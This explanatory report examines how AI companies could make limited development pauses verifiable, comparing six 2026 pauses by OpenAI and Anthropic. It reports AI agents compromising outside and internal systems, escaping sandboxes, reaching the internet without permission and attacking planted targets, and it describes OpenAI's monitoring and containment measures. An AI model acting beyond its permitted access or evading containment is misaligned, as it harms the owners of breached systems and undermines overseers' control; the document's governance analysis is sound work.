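# What an AI company must disclose for a limited development pause to be checked without exposing model weights or training data

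## What a limited pause is and why outsiders cannot see it

A limited pause is an AI company's commitment to temporarily stop or delay a named part of its development work while its other work continues. Two leading American developers announced such pauses in 2026. OpenAI had its largest reinforcement learning run on hold in August, as Heath reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

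Nobody outside either company could see this happen. A training run takes place on computers in a data centre, and a run that does not start leaves no public trace. Companies seldom say in advance when a run will begin, and the computers set aside for it can be busy with other work. Readers of the announcement therefore have only the company's word. To offer them more, the company has to disclose evidence of the pause, and it is difficult to find evidence that does not also reveal the model or its training data.

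### How developers build a model, and what they keep secret

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists mainly of a large set of learned numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a cluster of computers processes huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages start from those weights. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing software, and the training program adjusts the weights according to how well it did. Developers then test the model, often use it internally, and may release it to customers. A company can pause one of these stages while continuing the others. For example, it can pause pretraining but continue RL training on an existing model.

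Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Theft is also a safety risk because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training, as Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Training data is sensitive because rivals would like to copy a developer's choice of data, and because the data may include personal or licensed material. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, lists four grounds on which the company may cut material from its published risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

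Most evidence about a pause, such as when a training run began, how many chips it used and which staff worked on it, can be disclosed without revealing the weights. But some of it overlaps with what companies keep confidential. Anthropic forbids outside reviewers of its risk reports to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and size may be what separates forbidden work from permitted work during a pause. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued while Anthropic delayed its next large model. To check a pause like that, an outsider would have to learn at least that every run still going was below some size.

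### The three parts of a pause

A full description of a limited pause has three parts. The trigger is the capability, incident or shortfall in safeguards that starts the pause. The paused activity is the work that stops or slows, with any exemptions. The resumption condition is what must be true before that work may restart.

This form grew out of a debate in 2023. In that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in advanced AI work, and more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. That moratorium was to start at once, whatever any particular model could do. Months later Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed to tie a pause to test results instead. The two researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain,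 set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit.
2. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain work.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
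5. Developers resume only when the model has reached certain safety thresholds.

In the second step, the developer would stop training and deploying the model that failed and any similar models. It would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett left open how to measure whether two models are "similar". They also didn't settle where to set the danger threshold that starts a pause or the safety threshold that ends it, though they thought it might make sense to set the safety threshold higher, so that ending a pause would require the model to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it had failed.

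The paper considers who would monitor compliance at each of the first three steps and outlines four arrangements. In one, pausing is voluntary. In the others, developers bind each other by contract, a single auditor tests everyone's models, or the law requires the pause and a regulator oversees it. Under the voluntary arrangement, the paper says, "there is no reliable way to ensure compliance", since it rests on public pressure and on employees who speak up. The paper favours any of the other three over it. It also advises developers to plan ahead for how to use idle computing power on other projects during a pause. This is sensible for the company, but it means that a data centre running at full load during a pause does not prove whether the company is complying.

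In 2024, Karnofsky generalized this idea as if-then commitments. A developer commits that if a model has a given capability, given protections will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. He called the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model would have to ensure that determined users could not get this advice from it, and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it could do neither, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

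By then three companies had published policies of this type. OpenAI committed to continue developing a model only if it scored the model's risk after safeguards as "high" or lower, on a scale that ran up to "critical". Anthropic committed to pause as needed to keep its safeguards in step with its models. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". An outsider who learned that Google DeepMind had carried on could not conclude that it had broken its commitment, because the policy allowed it to carry on with extra protocols.

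### Promised, begun, held, ended

An outsider may want to know whether a company promised a pause, whether it started the pause, whether it kept to it, and whether it ended it on the stated terms. A published document can confirm only the promise, and sometimes outsiders don't have even that. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed only afterwards that it had slowed parts of its model development and testing in response to incidents with its models.

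Whether a pause began is harder to establish than it sounds, because a delay exists only relative to a baseline, meaning the earlier plan or the rate of work that would have applied without the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key paragraph of the November announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's paragraph names November and January, but a reader cannot tell from it whether November had ever been the plan.

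Confirming that a pause held requires showing that the company carried out no forbidden run on any computer it owned or rented, on any day of the period. A single inspection cannot show that, even if it is honest. A company could also keep the letter of its promise but lose most of the pause's effect through displacement, which means moving staff or computing power from the paused activity to other work that also makes models more capable. Much also depends on who decides when the pause ends. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, and only Anthropic can say whether it is.

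These gaps keep a public promise from being checkable. People can learn what a company intends from a public promise and cite it later, but a checkable promise also makes claims that could turn out to be false and gives someone outside the company a way to find out whether they are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, was asking for checkable promises when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

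Another LessWrong commenter argued that if Anthropic used its delay as cover to race ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. The argument has some force because Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and bars contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But the channel covers breaches of that policy, and an employee can report a breach with confidence only if the promise was clear enough to tell that it was broken. Employees may also not know what other teams are running. If nobody speaks up, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise or employees who knew of a breach stayed quiet.

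### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a public promise can change while outsiders watch. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly describes a commitment not to continue development or deployment unless adequate safeguards were in place before the next level.

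Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Under the narrower commitment that remains, Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

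Both triggers now depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. The company concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies, and outsiders are even less able to tell. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Such a pause may well be worth having, but the policy sets no terms that anyone could check it against.

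thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some concluded that safety promises from AI developers are worthless. But the old pledge was harder to check than it looked. In explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, even with full access to it, outsiders reading the policy could not have detected a failure to pause.

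The same revision also committed Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in certain cases, to letting outside reviewers read a nearly unredacted version and comment publicly. Anthropic keeps past versions of the policy online, so anyone can see how the promise changed, but not whether the company kept it. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than its own rules allowed. The public learned of this small lapse because Anthropic chose to report it.

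### The call for a pause that others can verify

In June 2026, four months after Anthropic loosened the pledge, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the company's *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. They wrote that Anthropic expected to join a coordinated pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that one company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because this would mainly change who is in front. The two positions are consistent, since Anthropic objects in both texts to stopping alone. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop needs some way to know that they have.

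"Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Favaro and Clark wrote. The inputs are general-purpose, and a developer that carries on in secret could gain the lead. They treated detecting a run as a lower standard than verifying a pause. It is already difficult to notice that a large run is under way somewhere, and verification also requires grounds for confidence that a developer has stopped. They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it (the resumption condition) and who adjudicates. A company that announces a pause on its own usually acts as its own adjudicator.

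Arms control is only a partial guide to checking a limited pause. Favaro and Clark themselves noted that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls the history of arms control an inadequate model for AI. A limited pause by a single company is easier to check in one way, because a company that wants outsiders to believe it can open records that a treaty cheat would hide. It is harder in another way, because the company goes on training other models, often on the same kind of chips. An observer has to tell the permitted training from the forbidden, which is harder than checking whether a missile silo exists.

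Four views have formed on what the company should disclose:

- A short dated statement from the company is enough, and the technical details should stay confidential because they could help thieves and competitors.
- Outside evaluators should examine the confidential evidence inside the company and publish their conclusions.
- The law should fix what a company must disclose and to whom, with penalties for false statements, because a company can withdraw or rewrite a voluntary promise.
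- Cryptographic methods and records of computing use should supply the proof, so that outsiders need not rely so heavily on the honesty of the company or its inspectors.

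## What OpenAI and Anthropic published about their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported three limited pauses between August and November 2026. Five of the six followed incidents in which the companies' models reached computer systems without permission. The sixth, Anthropic's delay in training its next model, did not follow an incident. The companies announced every pause after it had begun, and some after they had ended.

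### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line or a web browser. During the test, the agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly"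 and then decided, workload by workload, what could resume.

A second concern was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be that capable. The government, like the public, was relying on what OpenAI told it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

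In its 18 August post, OpenAI added that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and that this included a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them itself to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and extended its monitoring. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause, so readers can work out only that it fell between 20 July and 18 August. The words "intended for deployment" exclude any model that OpenAI was training purely for research, and OpenAI did not say which models the pause covered or how many.

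OpenAI announced a second pause in the same post. It put its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it used smaller training runs and tests to assess how its models behaved, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

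OpenAI described its new monitoring far more precisely. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word that the model produces) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These rules apply to all RL training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. An inspector with access to the alert logs could check whether staff follow such rules, but OpenAI did not state which of the rules had to be in operation before its largest run could go ahead.

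OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, and announced the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). That post is hard to reconcile with the August one. In August OpenAI described the run as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run. The September post also mentions several larger RL runs for future versions of Astra but reports the restart of only one. In August smaller training had continued while the largest run waited, but in September OpenAI was holding back "some smaller experimental training runs" after the large one had restarted. There may be a simple explanation for these differences, but unless OpenAI labels each run, outsiders cannot match the runs it paused with those it restarted.

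OpenAI published test results on 1 September, but they concerned Astra's release. In one experiment, it planted tempting targets around the hardest tasks of a hacking evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the future version of Astra that the restarted run was training, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had found the further evidence of alignment it had said it needed.

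METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Whatever the exact dates of the two-week pause, their stay must have overlapped with at least about a week of it. But the researchers came to assess OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their visit is not evidence that RL training stopped.

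OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the hack probably came to between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate does not include the cost of the pause itself. The cost of the pause depends on how much training OpenAI would otherwise have done, which OpenAI has not published.

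### The September pause and how it ended

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. In August, OpenAI alone had judged whether its research environments were safe enough to resume. The September incident suggests that a company can apply its own resumption condition in good faith and still be wrong.

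This pause was wider than the earlier ones. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted OpenAI as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. A pause with few exemptions is easier for an outsider to check because there is less permitted work to distinguish from forbidden work. But a reader still cannot tell which models counted as the most capable or what "defined broadly" covered. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

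On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI said that its pause had ended on 1 October. According to the post, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, both RL training and internal inference of its frontier models resumed that day, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Because the announcement came three weeks after the restart, an outsider trying to monitor the pause in the meantime would have been looking for signs of a stoppage that was over.

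OpenAI reported that during its pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and used them to escape their sandboxes (walled-off computing environments), move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and cut its research environments off from the internet. It wrote that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they did from its monitoring, but harder routes, or ones its monitoring would detect, may have remained.

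One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. After OpenAI reported it, Brotli released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That public record makes it likely that OpenAI did the security work it described, but the only evidence that training stopped in the meantime is OpenAI's statement. METR and Redwood had also found weaknesses during their summer visit. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

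On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs were working to comparable standards. OpenAI understands how models are built as well as anyone, so if it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, the public has little chance. The company also said it had published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it regards the figures as competitively sensitive. In principle, a record like this could help outsiders notice a slowdown, but it would be of limited use for a pause as short as 11 days, or for one confined to RL training, which does not aim to improve text prediction.

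### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic's incidents also arose from hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, because an outside partner had mistakenly left its test environment open to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

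Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. It had paused external cyber evaluations, in which outside organizations test the hacking ability of its unreleased models, and had briefly paused its internal ones. Both had resumed. It had also paused "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment consists of a practice task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rules for scoring the result. Most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated version of a new detector.

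These are the clearest resumption conditions that either company published. Anthropic had built a detector that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It put a modified version into the RL environments. For the external evaluations it published the practices that it asked its partners to commit to:

- Tests run in a sandbox without internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
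- The partner has the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor watches the test as it happens and ends any run that leaves its scope.

The pause in external evaluations was also the only one of the six that people outside the company could observe directly, since a testing organization knows whether Anthropic has stopped giving it models to test. Anthropic gave no dates for the RL pause and did not say how many environments it had stopped, so a reader cannot tell whether the pause halted a large or small part of RL training.

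Anthropic also described an earlier stoppage in April, months before the incidents. It froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than its systems could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after fixing them. In a separate security drive that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic can evidently specify conditions for resuming work, but it did not publish these criteria.

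Anthropic may not have thought it needed to. In the same post, it distinguished two kinds of pacing: decisions within one company to put safety before speed, and coordination across the whole field. It wrote that the coordination "should be legible and verifiable", but didn't write this about decisions within one company.

### The delay from November to January

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the longest of the six pauses. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic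 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the decision was not prompted by any actual or suspected incident and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed. Amodei also announced a separate measure, a 14-day waiting period for new models.

He called a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable". According to press reports by Mathur and Sambad English, Anthropic moved 100 staff to safety work, and smaller research projects continued.

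This is the only one of the six pauses for which the company gave any baseline, but the baseline is rough. Moving a start from 1 November to 31 January would delay it by 13 weeks, while moving it from 30 November to 1 January would delay it by less than five. With "at least six weeks" as the minimum, the delay could still be anywhere from six to 13 weeks.

### The six pauses compared

| | OpenAI: RL training | OpenAI: largest RL run | OpenAI: most capable models | Anthropic: RL environments | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Anthropic: next model |
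|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be Critical | Same | Research model gained limited internet access | Incidents disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Same | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard |
| **Paused activity** | RL training on latest models intended for deployment | One large run, not identified | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference | "Higher-risk" environments for unreleased models | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Pretraining |
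| **Start** | Not published | Not published | 20 September, counted back from the restart | Not published | Not published | November; day not published |
| **Expected end** | Not published; lasted two weeks | Not published; ended 28 August | No date reported; ended 1 October | Not published; partly over by 31 August | Not published; over by 31 August | January, or later if needed |
| **Baseline** | Not published | Not published | None reported | Not published | Not published | Month only |
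| **Exemptions** | Not listed | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | None reported | Lower-risk environments, not listed | Internal tests, after a brief pause | Smaller research projects |
| **Resumption condition** | Not published | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment; no measure given | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | New detector in place; manual review for some | Partners adopt published practices | Better weight security and alignment; no measure reported |
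| **Who decides** | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Outside check** | None published | None published | None reported | None published | None published, though partners could see it | None reported |

The companies gave the most detail about why they paused and what they repaired. The rows for the start, the baseline and the outside check are the emptiest, though an outsider would need them to catch a broken promise. Filling in the start and the baseline would take a few dates and a short description of the earlier plan, without involving the model weights or training data.

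### Whether anyone can tell that the November delay is real

The main objection to the November delay is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. One LessWrong commenter suspected an ordinary gap between training stages and asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". Another grew more suspicious after noticing that the delay would end at about the time the new US Congress took its seats. The end of the delay is just as hard to check, because Anthropic judges its own readiness. A restart in January will look the same from outside whether Anthropic has met a demanding standard or a lax one.

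The reply that an insider would blow the whistle is persuasive against the crudest deception, in which Anthropic announces a delay and trains the model anyway. Pretraining a leading model ties up many chips for a long time, and many employees would know about it. Another commenter added that by faking a pause, Anthropic would sacrifice the trust it has built for very minor gains. He made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gains might be large. If he is right, Anthropic's concern for its reputation would be a weaker safeguard in those months, when a pause matters most. Anthropic had also listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, on the basis of a prospectus, so investors could now bring claims as well if its chief executive made a false statement.

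The threat of exposure does much less to deter a milder exaggeration. Suppose the run was scheduled for November, chips or data were going to be late anyway, and Anthropic did the safety work while it waited. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" to give time for security and alignment, which allows for other reasons. An employee who thought safety had played only a small part would have no clear falsehood to report. They would need to show when the run would have started if Anthropic had not raised its standard, and colleagues could honestly disagree about that.

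Defenders of the announcement also point to what Anthropic has given up. One commenter argued that the company was making several sacrifices besides the delay, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The transfer of 100 staff is better evidence than a bare statement, because the people who moved know whether it happened. It is evidence that safety work is under way, but it does not show that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. A company can also most easily spare its researchers during a lull between two large training runs. The April move of 150 engineers does not show that pretraining was delayed either, since most of the teams in that effort had met their exit criteria by early summer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart,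 and the delay may also have lost Anthropic money. But Anthropic bears these losses only if the delay is real, so they cannot be used to prove it.

Amodei appeals to Anthropic's record. He wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it. He added that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. The objection depends on this last possibility, which a good record does not rule out.

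Anthropic probably did not start pretraining its next model in November. It is much less certain that the company would have started then without the new standard, and there is no public basis for predicting whether the standard will be ready in January. The doubt about whether it delayed training would be fairly easy to reduce. A company about to train a model of this size almost certainly has a dated schedule, because it must reserve chips and staff well ahead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. They could compare the schedules from before and after the decision and publish the difference in weeks.

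## The case for a short public statement and confidential details

Anthropic could also publish the difference between its schedules without waiting for an evaluator. But developers have reasons to say little about a pause, and some concern the public as much as the company. The argument is that a company should announce the pause, describe the paused work in general terms, say roughly when it expects to resume, and keep everything else confidential.

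### Why developers hold details back

Developers fear the theft of their techniques as well as their weights. When Anthropic announced its November delay, Mathur reported, it also described new, highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, built to make both the weights and the underlying technology harder to steal. It plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, meaning the techniques that make training cheaper or more effective. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file that a thief has to reach and copy, but a technique may fit into a paragraph. A company could therefore easily reveal a technique by accident in a public report, though it is unlikely to reveal its weights that way.

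The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. A person who knew of the labs' past dealings said that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Where they overlap, a company cannot protect its secrets without also withholding evidence about safety.

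On 5 November 2026, METR published a report which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions that day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that this would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the decision a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

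His argument goes beyond protecting trade secrets, because even a company with no interest in profit would have a reason to withhold the techniques behind the speedup. METR was concerned that AI might improve so quickly that dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. If its report had described those techniques, other developers could have copied them, and dangerous capabilities might have arrived sooner.

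The argument works only if the redacted passages contained something that rivals could use and did not already know. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic's closest rival may know many of the same techniques. Developers further behind might learn more. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without reading the passages. McCandlish's two reasons, protecting the public and protecting Anthropic's commercial lead, also apply to much the same material, so a reader cannot tell which one led to a particular cut.

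Some of the roadmap is already public. METR was able to publish that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI to do AI research. A rival can learn from this where to look, but not what to do. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research, such as a shortage of data or chips, and thezvi complained about the removal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An account of the bottlenecks could help a competitor decide where to invest, but a government would need the same account to judge how much time it has.

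Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not simply hiding bad news. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei had said in September that the company could remove sensitive details from evaluators' reports but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. Anthropic also let METR publish its main finding, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Amodei has also written that publishing detailed risk analyses improves oversight. This conflicts with McCandlish's position only where a risk analysis would also serve as instructions for speeding up AI development.

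A pause notice would rarely have to include such instructions. METR was trying to explain why research had sped up, whereas a company announcing a pause only has to show that certain work stopped. McCandlish's argument therefore applies to only some of the information an outsider might ask for.

### What each kind of detail gives away

The table lists what a competent reader could learn from each item that a company might publish about a pause.

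| Published item | Model weights | Training data | Research methods | Commercial timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start and end dates** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A likely launch window |
| **Resumption condition** | Nothing, unless it points to an unrepaired weakness | Nothing | Little | When work might restart |
| **Name of the activity** | Nothing | Nothing | Little if general; a new technique if specific | Which stage the next model has reached |
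| **Total computing power** | Rough number of weights, if the figure covers one run | Rough quantity, if the figure covers one run | Little | Scale and cost of the next model |
| **Division of computing power between activities** | Nothing | Nothing | Where the company expects its next gains | Possibly that a model is nearly finished |
| **Scores of unreleased models** | Nothing, but high scores may attract thieves | Nothing | Little | How far ahead the company is |
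| **Architecture** | Their number and arrangement, but not their values | Nothing | A great deal | Little |
| **Data sources** | Nothing | Part of its content | How the company chooses data | Little |
| **Unrepaired security weakness** | Possibly a way to steal them | Possibly a way to steal it | Possibly a way to steal them | That a restart may have to wait for the repair |

Anthropic has already tolerated the publication of some dates. METR's heavily redacted report still gave the months in which the company finished training three unreleased models: July, August to September, and September to October. Future dates are more sensitive than these past ones, because a rival who knows when pretraining will start can estimate when the model will be ready and plan its own launch accordingly. But Amodei published the month of the next run in advance. He also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed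 the general release of some advanced models, as Sambad English reported, so the company evidently does not keep every change to its launch plans secret.

A company can also name a model without describing it. METR's report called the three models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, code names that Anthropic supplied and did not use internally. With a label like this, readers could have told whether OpenAI restarted the same large RL run that it had paused. The company also needs to name the activity it pauses. "Pretraining" and "RL training" are safe because every leading developer does both, but a more specific name could reveal a new technique.

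Computing power is harder to disclose safely. Developers with more of it generally train larger models on more data, so a specialist who knows how much a single training run used can estimate the sizes of the model and dataset, which Anthropic keeps confidential. The company-wide total reveals less about any one model, but it is also less useful for checking a pause because it can stay the same when work moves between projects.

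To notice such a move, an outsider would want to know how the company divides its computing power between pretraining, RL training and experiments. Rivals would want to know this too, because the division indicates which methods the company expects to succeed. Developers therefore have a stronger case for keeping it confidential than for withholding dates or names. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, says that Anthropic gave METR figures on training compute in each area. METR's public conclusion about training compute was much more general.

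Rivals can learn from an unreleased model's test scores how far ahead a company is, but not how it got there. Anthropic has published some of these scores. On a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such scores can change what the public believes. In his post on METR's report, thezvi wrote that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models' scores ruled this out. During a limited pause, scores like these could show that a company's models were still improving through work it had not paused. Publishing a very high score on a hacking test is risky, however, because it shows thieves which weights are most worth stealing.

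Knowing a model's architecture, the design of its network, would directly help competitors. NDTV reported that Anthropic withholds it even from METR, whose staff otherwise have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. This restriction barely hinders outsiders who are checking a pause. They need to know whether a training run took place, and they can find that out without knowing how the model works.

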